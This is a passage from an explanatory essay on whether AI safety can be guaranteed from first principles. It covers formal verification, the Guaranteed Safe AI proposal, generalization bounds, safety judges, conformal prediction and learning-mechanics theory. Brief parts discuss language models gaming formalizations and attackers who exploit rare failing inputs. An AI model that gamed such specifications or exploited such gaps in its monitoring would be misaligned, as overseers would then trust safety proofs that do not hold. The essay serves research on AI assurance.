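If the motor moves the cart by k times u, the new distance is x(1 − k/2). For any k between 0.5 and 2, V falls to at most 9/16 of its value, so one proof covers every motor in that range. With the same network and k = 5, the new distance is −1.5x, and the cart swings further out at every step.

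A barrier certificate adapts the idea to safety. It is a function of the system's state that is negative at the start, is zero or more in every unsafe state, and never rises from negative to zero as the system runs. In the car example, v²/(2B) − d is one. For harder systems, researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate and then try to verify it. As of 2024, according to Teuber and colleagues, nobody had verified such a certificate in continuous time for anything beyond simple linear controllers. Other proofs of safety over unlimited time had handled networks of up to about 30 units in similar settings, while the largest network in Teuber and colleagues' work had 270.

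Most tools prove properties only over a fixed period. They start with a set of possible states, compute bounds on what the network and the physics can do in one step, and repeat. The bounds loosen with each step, so the proofs typically cover only seconds. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four such tools on 12 benchmark systems. None of the networks has more than a thousand units or five hidden layers. All four tools proved that a car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows down, and none took longer than about three seconds. Proving that a small drone reaches and holds the right altitude was harder. One tool needed nearly an hour, and another succeeded only after the range of starting positions and speeds was shrunk a hundredfold. No tool proved that the controller for a spacecraft docking manoeuvre obeys the full speed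 limit, though simulations suggest that it does. Overall, the results hardly changed from 2025.

Some of the verdicts depend on assumptions about the network's surroundings. In the aircraft benchmark, the pilot may follow a piece of advice with any of several accelerations. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved safety if the pilot always picks the middle option and found a near collision if the pilot always picks the worst. In a pendulum benchmark, three tools modelled the controller as acting every 0.05 seconds and proved that it works. The fourth modelled it as acting continuously and found that it fails. Developers can look up the controller's timing in a data sheet, but the pilot's behaviour is harder to establish.

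### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems in general, including very capable ones. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. In the car example, the world model is the equations of motion, the specification is the rule that d stays above zero, and the verifier's output is the four-step proof.

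The proposal allows different degrees of rigour. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, a set of causal models that human experts have audited, or a description proved to be a sound simplification of physical law. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete formal account of everything people want. Dalrymple and colleagues regard the weakest options as inadequate for a high-assurance guarantee. They also recognise that the strong ones are hard to achieve for a chatbot. A formal rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts.

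They give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − δ)ⁿ.

This is reasonable, but the guarantee depends heavily on δ. With one step a second and a δ of one in a million, the formula allows a failure in about one hour out of 280. A limit of one failure in a billion hours would need a δ of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Developers who tried to establish that figure by testing the world model would face the same statistical problem as those who test the network.

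They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. That doesn't quite follow, because such a system needs to find only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to exclude every plan that causes harm. People also can't audit a model encoded in a network's weights. Finally, they argue more convincingly that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

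Andrew Dickson made the most detailed written case against the programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used formal tools to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they checked for errors in the code, not whether the landing would succeed. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk on Mars missions. Dickson also considers a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. Such a proof would require predicting what a new virus would do, which would mean simulating a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A commenter replied that the original proposal was only for a machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. That is far more feasible because it requires no model of the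 body, but it doesn't protect against pathogens that aren't on the list.

Dickson also notes that a user who receives a proof about a chatbot cannot check that the system answering over the internet is the one in the proof. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three components only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather that person spent the time examining specific threats directly.

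Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann argues that a model doesn't have to be exact if it errs only on the cautious side. For example, it can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature. The proof for every k between 0.5 and 2 works the same way. Ammann adds that proofs can cover short periods, and that a monitor can compare the world with the model and hand control to a simpler system if they diverge.

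This is a good answer for motors and temperatures. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving the property for each one, which is feasible for a pilot with three accelerations to choose from. But a commenter under Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a cautious model of human psychology. People might do so many different things after reading a chatbot's answer that almost any answer could lead to harm. Developers could not prove any useful chatbot safe using a model that included all of these behaviours, and the model would no longer be cautious if they left some out.

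The largest test of these ideas, the Safeguarded AI programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has changed direction. Dalrymple originally led the programme, and Ammann is now its director. It had planned to pay for specialised AI systems that would use its mathematical tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI systems had improved so quickly that the agency would do better to expand the tools themselves. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Much of what engineers need to model in these fields is digital, so the gap between model and reality should be narrower than it is for medicine or conversation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists guaranteed safety by design as a research priority,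 but acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build.

### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Proofs used to take a lot of work, because experts had to write them in a form that a computer could check. The amount of work is falling quickly. Lance Fortnow recounts how, in October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof. Murray's work on rounding errors is closer to everyday engineering. Murray developed the main ideas in discussion with AI systems and used those systems to write the proofs for Rocq, a program that checks every step. Murray didn't have to write the proofs line by line, but still had to audit the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems to confirm that the proofs established the right thing.

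This should help most where the obstacle was labour. AI systems could write the rounding analysis for a particular processor, search for the safe region of a new vehicle, or turn a verifier's result into a proof that a small program can check. They could also make it practical to train many candidate networks and keep one that has a proof. They could not make a false property true, so the six collision-avoidance networks that failed would still fail.

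Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help more with proving than with modelling or specification, and later evidence mostly supports this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that when language models translate ordinary language into formal specifications, the results are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. A proof built on such a translation can create false confidence. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), which tested two models on 303 logic problems, raises the same concern about Guaranteed Safe AI. A proof checker guarantees that the conclusion follows from the formal statements, but not that those statements match the original problem.

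World models have a similar weakness. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) examined formal models that AI systems wrote from descriptions of games and other situations. Of 135 game models, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. An exact match is a strict standard and the benchmark was small, but the average structural agreement score was only 0.366 out of 1, so most of the differences were not trivial. Some models included moves that the game did not have, and a safety proof about such a model would be about a different game.

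Proofs that are easy to produce can help people find some of these errors. An engineer could use a prover to check whether a draft specification permits a known crash, or to find surprising situations it allows, and then revise it. In the car example, the engineer might find that the theorem fails when the car ahead brakes. This makes a specification easier to criticise, but someone has to recognise which of its consequences are unacceptable. For a chatbot, that means deciding in advance which answers count as dangerous, and people disagree about that.

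Validating a world model also requires evidence from outside the proof. An AI system could save time by designing the experiments and analysing the results, but the braking rate B on a wet road still has to come from physical tests with real tyres.

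## What generalization bounds guarantee

A generalization bound is a theorem from statistical learning theory that limits how often a trained network will be wrong on new examples from the same source as the labelled examples its developers supplied. It doesn't require a formula for what a stop sign looks like or a model of the road. It holds for any weights, however training found them, so it doesn't matter that nobody designed them. It also covers inputs that nobody has tried, as a first-principles claim should. However, the error rates it can guarantee are high.

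A generalization bound has to use some fact about the network besides its error on the training examples, because a program that stored every training example in a table would get all of them right and have to guess on everything else. In the simplest version, this fact is the length of the network's description.

### Counting the possible networks

Suppose a network gets all n training examples right, and developers can write it down in K bits, using a format they chose before seeing the examples. The derivation takes four steps:

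1. There are only 2ᴷ strings of K bits, so training picked one of at most 2ᴷ networks.
2. Take any of these networks with a true error rate above ε. The chance that it gets n independent examples right is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn).
3. The chance that at least one such network gets them all right is at most the sum of the separate chances, or 2ᴷe^(−εn).
4. Set this equal to a small probability δ and solve for ε.

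So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is at most

(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The term K ln 2 accounts for training's search through a huge number of networks for one that fits the examples. The more networks there are to choose from, the more likely a bad one fits by luck. If developers fix the network before anyone draws the examples, there is only one candidate and K is zero. At 95% confidence the formula then gives 3/n, the familiar rule for a test with no errors.

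Most networks make some mistakes on their training examples. For these, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a version with a square root:

true error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

PAC-Bayes bounds are more general. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the examples, developers choose a probability distribution P over networks. Training produces another distribution, Q, and the system draws its weights at random from Q. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, give a typical form:

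average true error ≤ average training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / 2n].

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. If Q is a single network that had probability 2⁻ᴷ under P, the divergence is K ln 2, and the bound matches the previous formula except for a small logarithmic term. The bound holds for any P that doesn't depend on the training examples, though a poor choice makes it weaker.

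### A one-megabyte network and a billion examples

Take a network with a description of 8 million bits, or one megabyte, which is tiny by current standards. If it makes no errors on a billion independent examples, the simple formula guarantees an error rate of at most 5.5 × 10⁻³, about one in 180. The same number of clean examples supports a far stronger claim in a held-out test:

| Evidence | Examples, all correct | Guaranteed error rate |
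|---|---|---|
| Compression bound, K = 8 million | 10⁹ | 5.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Held-out test | 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Compression bound, K = 8 million | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Held-out test | 3 × 10⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

This comparison slightly favors testing, because held-out examples can't be used for training. But developers don't need to hold out many. If the model fails on none of the test examples, about 540 are enough to match the bound's one in 180, and holding out 1% of the billion would support a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷.

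The gap is even wider when the network makes mistakes on its training data. With a training error of 2%, the square-root formula guarantees only an error of at most 7.3%. Madras and colleagues use a version by Tolstikhin and Seldin that is tighter when the training error is low, and it gives 4.6% for this network.

The bound gives a good explanation of why learning works. There are too few one-megabyte networks for one of them to fit a billion examples by luck, so a network that does fit them must have captured some regularity in the data. This explanation requires no test data. But the same examples would support a safety number much better if they were used for testing instead of training.

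### From vacuous bounds to language models

For a long time the bounds for real networks were vacuous, meaning they guaranteed nothing better than guessing. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, explain that the classical theory had to account for every function a network of a given shape could compute, so a useful bound required at least about as many training examples as weights. For a standard set of handwritten digits, 72 units in the first layer were enough to make such a bound vacuous.

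Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels, and ordinary networks still learned to reproduce nearly all of them. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so these networks could only guess on new images. A valid bound therefore can't depend on only the shape of the network and its training error, which rules out a family of explanations for why networks generalize.

Dziugaite and Roy looked for a wide region around the trained weights in which other settings worked nearly as well. If the region is wide, the weights need only a rough description, which is short. On a two-class version of the digit task, they proved upper bounds of 16% to 22% on the error rate, while the error measured on held-out data was about 3%.

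Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. They trained a version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, that was restricted so that the trained model would have a very short description. The bound guaranteed that this model would predict the next token (fragment of text) wrongly at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The restricted model often wrote ungrammatical text. The bound was vacuous for GPT-2 trained in the normal way.

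A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues counted tokens instead of whole documents as data points, which made n much larger (*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, 2024). This gave non-vacuous bounds for models that write well, up to the 70-billion-weight LLaMA2, after the models were compressed to 2 to 4 bits per weight.

But tokens in a document are not independent, and the theorem that accounts for this gives a narrower guarantee. It bounds the model's average error when the next token of each passage in the training data is drawn afresh. It doesn't cover passages outside the training data, which are mostly what chatbot users write.

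### Shorter descriptions

More recent work has mostly tried to reduce K. Storing the weights takes bits for every weight, even those that hold little information from training. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a model by how it was trained. A student model generates many candidate texts. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects one by a rule that makes the selected texts statistically like the teacher's own, and the student trains on it. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the description only needs to list which ones the teacher selected. Each entry is short if the two models nearly agree.

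For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, a common recipe, the description came to about one bit per weight. Larger models needed fewer bits per weight, and they also needed fewer bits in total to reach the same loss. This helps explain why adding weights doesn't simply lead to memorising. The resulting bounds apply to the student rather than the teacher. They are tighter than those from 4-bit compression, even assuming that 4-bit compression loses no accuracy.

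These are the best bounds of their kind, but they are still far weaker than a safety claim needs. At one bit per weight and 20 tokens per weight, K/n is 1/20, and the simple formula would only guarantee an error rate below 3.5%, even if the tokens were independent and the model made no mistakes on them. To guarantee an error rate below one in a billion from 20 trillion tokens, a model with a trillion weights would need a description of about 29,000 bits, or less than 4 kilobytes.

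Small changes to a model can have descriptions that short. Since P can be anything that doesn't depend on the examples, it can be built around an existing model, and K then counts only what further training changed. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this to training in which a program checks each answer, for example by running the model's code against tests, and rewards the correct ones. They trained a teacher model with 4 billion weights in the usual way, then transferred its skill to a student that could differ from the original model only through a small set of adjustable numbers. They rounded each of these numbers to one of five values.

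In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% higher than the original model's and within 6% to 11% of the student's measured accuracy. So the student had learned something that carries over to new problems of the same kind.

The application closest to safety is a judge, a language model that labels another model's answers safe or unsafe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, adapted existing judges to four sets of labelled conversations. For the smallest Llama Guard model they report:

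| Data set | Labelled examples | Error in testing | Guaranteed maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 20.4% | 39.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 16.4% | 29.7% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 28.7% | 31.6% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 21.3% | 22.6% |

On the largest set, the guarantee is only 1.3 percentage points above the measured error. Lamb and colleagues also compared their bounds with held-out tests, which gave tighter guarantees once developers set aside about 10% of the data on the two smallest sets and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two methods stayed within 3 percentage points of each other. The bounds are therefore most useful when labelled examples are too scarce to hold out for testing.

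One of the changes to a judge took just 80 bits to describe. If a judge with a change that small made no mistakes on 300,000 examples, the simple formula would guarantee an error rate of at most about one in 5,000, compared with one in 100,000 for a held-out test of the same size. That guarantee is only 20 times weaker, and it leaves all the data available for training. The real judges are wrong about a fifth of the time, and this limits what the formula can guarantee for them more than the size of the change does.

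This method requires that the original model was not trained on the examples. If it was, P depends on them and the theorem doesn't apply. Training on public data sets is hard to rule out, because few developers publish all their training data.

### Guarantees for unmodified networks

A guarantee for a compressed network is of limited use to a developer who wants to deploy the original. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) proposes a bound for the original network. The method divides the input space into 200 regions and computes the bound from the training error and the number of training images in each region. For 30 image classifiers with test errors between 12% and 30%, the bounds range from about 30% to 56%.

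This result fails for a table that stores the 1.28 million training images with their labels and gives a wrong label to every other image. The table's training error is zero, and the number of images in each region is the same as before. For most of the 30 networks, the tightest version of the bound is the training error plus 26.5 percentage points, so it would guarantee that the table is wrong at most 26.5% of the time. In fact the table would be wrong on practically every new image. The bound has the same problem with the networks that learned random labels. Than and Phan place no restriction on how a network may depend on its training data, so the theorem seems to be missing a condition, and its figures shouldn't count as guarantees until someone adds that condition.

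In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) bound a network's error rate by training a second, simpler network for which a good bound is available, then counting how often the two disagree on fresh unlabelled images. The original network can be wrong only where the simpler one is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the simpler network's error rate plus the disagreement rate.

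For a digit classifier with a test error of 0.50%, this method guaranteed an error of at most 1.79%. For a classifier of small colour images with a test error of 5.84%, it guaranteed at most 17.36%. These were the tightest guarantees, and both relied on a held-out test, because Bazinet and colleagues had trained the simpler network on a random part of the labelled data and tested it on the rest. Using a compressed network as the simpler network gave looser guarantees of 3.45% and 35.06%.

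### Inputs from a different source

All of these theorems assume that the inputs a network receives in use come from the same source as the examples. When they don't, researchers call the change "distribution shift". A bound can be extended to cover a limited shift. If no kind of input is more than W times as common in use as in the original source, the error rate in use is at most W times the error rate on inputs from that source.

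The failure rate can reach this limit, as in the earlier example, where snow-covered stop signs became 1,000 times as common and the network's failure rate rose by the same factor. The guarantee applies in a new place only if someone can justify a value for W. The original data can't supply that value, since W depends on where people will use the network. If a kind of input was missing from the data, W is infinite and the bound puts no limit on the failure rate.

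Developers can instead collect labelled examples from the new source. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for this case. It has no compression term because training never used the new examples, so the guarantee comes from an ordinary held-out test.

For a judge, the source includes the model it monitors. Lamb and colleagues' guarantees hold only while that model, its standing instructions and the mix of prompts stay the same, so each update to the model requires a new guarantee.

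### Averages and attackers

A network with an average error of one in 180 may fail every time on one input in 180 and never on the rest. This matters little if users encounter those inputs at random, but an attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly.

Adversarial-risk bounds deal with part of this problem by counting an input as an error if some change within a stated distance would make the network's answer wrong. The loss is still either 0 or 1, so the same kind of theorem applies. Than and Phan list a 2024 bound of this type by Mustafa and colleagues, which covers only networks that draw their weights at random.

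A verifier can give the same guarantee more directly. If it proves that the network labels 3,000 randomly drawn photographs correctly under every small change, developers can claim with 95% confidence that this holds for at least 99.9% of new photographs from the same source. The guarantee covers only attackers who start with a random photograph from that source and alter it slightly.

Developers may also want to limit a statistic other than the average loss, such as the 95th percentile. Prompt Risk Control, a method by Zollo and colleagues that Madras and colleagues describe, does this using held-out data. The limit reflects bad cases that an average hides, but it is still guaranteed only if future inputs resemble the held-out ones.

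### The measured loss and the feared harm

The bounds for language models limit the error in predicting text, which is a poor measure of danger. A model that accurately continues a nerve-agent recipe has a lower error on that text than one that refuses. Lotfi and colleagues found in 2024 that the chat versions of LLaMA had weaker guarantees than the originals, because training for dialogue had made them worse at predicting ordinary text. Ranking models by these bounds would therefore favour the originals. Lotfi and colleagues also warned in 2023 that the bounds may not capture problems such as bias.

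A judge's error rate is more closely related to the harm, but it gives a missed dangerous answer the same weight as a false alarm. If one answer in 20 is dangerous, a judge that labels every answer safe has an error rate of only 5%.

This limitation is the easiest to remove in principle. Zhu and colleagues' theorem applies to any score with fixed upper and lower limits, so developers could score each answer 1 if it contains dangerous instructions and 0 otherwise. They would still need a reliable way to score the answers, as in ordinary testing.

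### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction changes the output instead of trying to prove a low error rate. The system gives a set of possible answers, and the theorem guarantees how often the set contains the right one. For a network that reads road signs, it works like this:

1. Collect labelled photographs that training did not use.
2. For each one, compute a score that is high when the network gives the correct label little weight.
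3. Choose a threshold from these scores.
4. For a new photograph, output every label with a score no higher than the threshold.

Suppose there are nine photographs, and the threshold is the highest score any of them gets for its correct label. If a new photograph comes from the same source, each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest such score. The new photograph's score therefore exceeds the threshold at most one time in ten, so the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time.

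The argument assumes nothing about the network. It requires only that the ten photographs were equally likely to come in any order, which is a weaker condition than full independence. A car can use the result by slowing down whenever the set contains both "stop" and "speed limit".

The 90% is again an average, so the sets could include the correct label for nearly every clear sign and miss it for most snow-covered ones. The guarantee also fails under distribution shift unless developers know how to reweight the scores. As Lamb and colleagues point out, guarantees of this kind depend only on the held-out results and their number. To miss the correct label at most once in a billion photographs, developers need at least 999,999,999 labelled photographs for step 1. With fewer, the guarantee holds only if the method puts every possible label in the set.

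## Whether there can be a physics of how networks learn

Generalization bounds hold no matter how training found the weights, so they don't use what people know about training. A theory of the training process might support stronger claims. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is already emerging and will resemble physics.

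Simon and colleagues are optimistic about a physics of learning because developers write the rule for adjusting the weights before training starts and can record every weight at every step, whereas physicists often have to infer the equations of motion from observations. They think the obstacle is complexity, since billions of weights influence one another and nobody has a simple description of the data.

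Learning mechanics would handle this complexity as physics does, by predicting a few summary quantities instead of following every part. Simon and colleagues want a theory that starts from first principles, makes numerical predictions that experiments can refute, and has explicit limits on where it applies. They also say the field emphasizes accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds.

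Researchers developing a theory of training hope it will help safety by identifying the variables that regulators need to describe large models, and by giving research on networks' internal mechanisms a firmer basis. In *learning mechanics*, an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds some of this work, Kunin compares training with building a bridge. An engineer designs the bridge itself, while a developer designs only the process that produces the network, so it is hard to tell how a design choice will affect the result. A theory of training would help developers predict those effects.

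### A network simple enough to solve

Physicists learn a lot from systems they can solve exactly, such as a weight on a spring. One counterpart for neural networks is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no ReLUs. It can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, but it learns differently.

The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and turns an input x into a×b×x. Suppose the correct multiple is s. Training then has to bring the product u = ab up to s, and for an input of 1 the loss can be ½(s − u)². If the weights start out equal and positive, and the steps are very small, the calculation goes as follows:

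1. Training increases a at the rate (s − u)b, and b at the rate (s − u)a.
2. The product u therefore grows at the rate (s − u)(a² + b²), which is 2u(s − u) because a and b are equal.
3. The solution is u(t) = s / [1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)], where u₀ is the starting value of u and t is the number of steps times the step size.

The product follows an S-shaped curve. It hardly changes at first, because its growth rate is proportional to its size, then rises quickly and levels off at s. Starting from 0.001, it gets halfway to a target of 4 at t ≈ 1.0, but halfway to a target of 1 only at t ≈ 3.5. A network with a single weight starting near zero gets halfway at t ≈ 0.7 in both cases.

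Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that many separate equations like this one can describe how a large deep linear network learns, given certain assumptions about the data and the starting weights. Each equation covers one pattern linking inputs to outputs, and the network learns the strongest patterns first. Simulations in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) confirmed that the solution is accurate for deep linear networks that start from small random weights. For networks with curved functions inside their units, Saxe and colleagues found that it was at best a reasonable approximation, and its accuracy depended on the problem.

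The general lesson applies to ordinary networks better than the formula does. Simon and colleagues cite several studies in which such networks learned simple functions before complicated ones. By the same reasoning, a chatbot might learn late, or never, to refuse a type of dangerous request that is rare in its training data. But nobody can use these equations to calculate when a real chatbot will learn to refuse such requests.

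### A law for the loss

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as developers increase the number of weights, the amount of data or the amount of computation. A common formula for such a scaling law is

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α),

where C is any one of the three, L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches, and researchers fit A and α to measurements. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of weights reduced the loss by about 5%. At that rate, halving the loss would take more than 13 doublings, or roughly 10,000 times as many weights.

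Kepler similarly described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them. A fitted curve can predict well without showing where it will fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a scaling law's slope can differ between experimental regimes and recommends treating the law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and derived the exponent α from properties of the text, for the case in which the amount of data is the bottleneck:

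1. Tokens that are far apart in a text tell a reader less about each other. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β).
2. With P tokens of training text, random noise in the observed correlations is about 1/√P. A model can learn only from correlations that stand out from the noise, so it can make use of roughly the last P^(1/(2β)) tokens.
3. More context makes the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty that still more context could remove falls as n^(−γ).
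4. Combining these, the loss above its floor falls as P^(−γ/(2β)), so α = γ/(2β).

They measured a γ of 0.325 for a collection of short stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. If β were 1, for example, the γ for the short stories would give an α of about 0.16, and ten times as much text would remove about 31% of the loss above the floor. The predicted slopes closely matched the measured ones for two families of language model on both collections, without any adjustment to fit the loss curves.

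This prediction comes closer to a first-principles law than a fitted curve does, but it covers only small models and small collections of text. It also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context is available, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to be false for shallow networks. They had to estimate γ from the losses of trained networks because counting every long passage directly is infeasible. The estimate is therefore not fully independent of the networks whose behavior it helps predict, although three network designs gave consistent values.

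Researchers also still dispute the origin of scaling laws. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes power laws in networks trained on random walks, which have no obvious power law of their own. Simon and colleagues conclude that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings.

### A correct prediction with a disputed explanation

The field's main practical success concerns the step size. Developers want to find the best step size on a small, cheap network and reuse it on a large one, but the best value usually changes with the network's width (the number of units in each layer).

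A unit in a layer of width n adds up n products. At the start the weights are random, so the products partly cancel and their total grows only as √n. The changes made by training tend to push the total in the same direction, so their sum grows as n. If one step increases each product by 0.001, the total rises by 0.128 at width 128 and by 8.2 at width 8,192. Dividing the step size by the width keeps the change in the total the same at every width.

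Yang and colleagues (2022) presented a recipe called µP for scaling the step size and starting weights of each type of layer in *Tensor Programs V*. In their image classifiers, the best step size at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192. With the usual scaling, it shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. They also tuned a language model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as a full training run.

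However, the derivation of µP assumes that the network's width is far larger than the number of training steps, and in practice the reverse is true. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, list several such false assumptions and ask why µP works anyway. µP differs from the usual scaling in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations. Nearly all the benefit came from larger steps in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) puts more emphasis on weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

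A developer who only wants a good step size doesn't need to resolve this disagreement, since a wrong prediction wastes money and is quickly noticed. Someone making a safety claim about untested conditions does need to know why the law holds, because the reason determines where it stops holding.

### Whether a network's answer is an average

The melting temperature of a weak link is dependable because it reflects the behaviour of an enormous number of atoms. An average of n independent quantities typically strays from its expected value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. For 10²² atoms, about as many as in half a gram of aluminium, the deviation is one part in 10¹¹. Simon similarly says in the Imbue interview that 100 gas particles are very hard to describe, but a much larger number obey a simple law. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's co-founder, adds that people can't say exactly how the water in a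 glass will move, but they know it won't jump out.

Physics can rule out a whole class of outcomes without tracking the details, and safety engineers would like a similar guarantee for neural networks. Water stays in a glass because leaving it would require a vast number of molecules to move upwards together by chance. But a chatbot can give a dangerous answer without any such coincidence. A single unusual prompt may be enough, and it may produce the same answer every time.

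Scaling laws, like generalization bounds, describe averages over many inputs, so they reveal little about any one prompt. Suppose a law predicts that a network's error rate is 1%, and the prediction is accurate to within 0.1 percentage points. If the network gives a catastrophic answer to one prompt in a million, this adds 0.0001 percentage points to the error rate, a thousandth of the law's margin of error. The prediction could therefore be correct even if the network were far too dangerous to use.

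A defender of the analogy could reply that each answer is also a kind of average, because thousands of units contribute to it. In theories of infinitely wide networks, random differences between units do average out for each input, and Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. A future theory might therefore predict individual answers as well as error rates. But averaging out the random starting weights would only make separately trained networks agree, and if one learned something dangerous from the data, the others probably would too.

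Averaging also gives little protection against an attacker, who can coordinate many small changes in a way that a fuel fire acting on atoms can't. Suppose a unit adds up the 150,528 brightness values of a full-size photograph, each multiplied by a weight of 1 or −1. If every value goes up or down by one step at random, the total typically changes by about 388 steps, the square root of 150,528. An attacker who matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight can move the total by 150,528 steps.

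Overall error rates are therefore the most promising safety-relevant quantities for such a law, as long as the mix of inputs stays the same. The share of harmless requests that a chatbot refuses might also follow one. Simon and colleagues caution, however, that most summary quantities don't obey a simple general law, or don't seem to until someone plots them against the right variable. The rate of a very rare harm is also an average, so a law for it may exist. But to support a claim of one failure in a billion, developers would have to extend the law far beyond the failures they could count, and would need a theory to justify doing so.

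A chatbot's worst answer to any possible prompt is much less likely to follow a law, though some extreme quantities do. One is the sharpness of the loss, which is its greatest curvature in any direction. If the loss is ½kw², its curvature is k, and a gradient step of size η multiplies the weight w by 1 − ηk, so once k exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. When researchers train typical networks on all the data at every step, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and stays close to it, probably because overshooting makes the weights oscillate, which pushes them towards flatter regions. A worst case can thus be predictable if some mechanism in training controls it. Researchers in learning mechanics have not found a comparable mechanism that limits how harmful a chatbot's worst answer can be.

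### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is a separate programme, based on work by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data, and researchers use the theory to try to predict which settings learning will favour.

Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how complex a solution is. To define it, take all the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Two cases with two weights show how this works:

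- If the loss is a² + b², the set is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1.
- If the loss is a², the value of b makes no difference. The set is a strip with width 2√ε, so λ is ½.

In classical statistical models with d weights, λ is d/2, so it can be found by counting the weights. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that this rule fails for neural networks. The two-weight linear network is a simple example. If the correct multiple is 0, the loss is ½(ab)², which stays at 0 for any value of one weight as long as the other is 0. This makes λ equal to ½ instead of 1.

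The theory's main results concern Bayesian learning, which gives every setting of the weights a probability based on how well it fits the data. With n examples, Bayesian learning favours the solution with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n,

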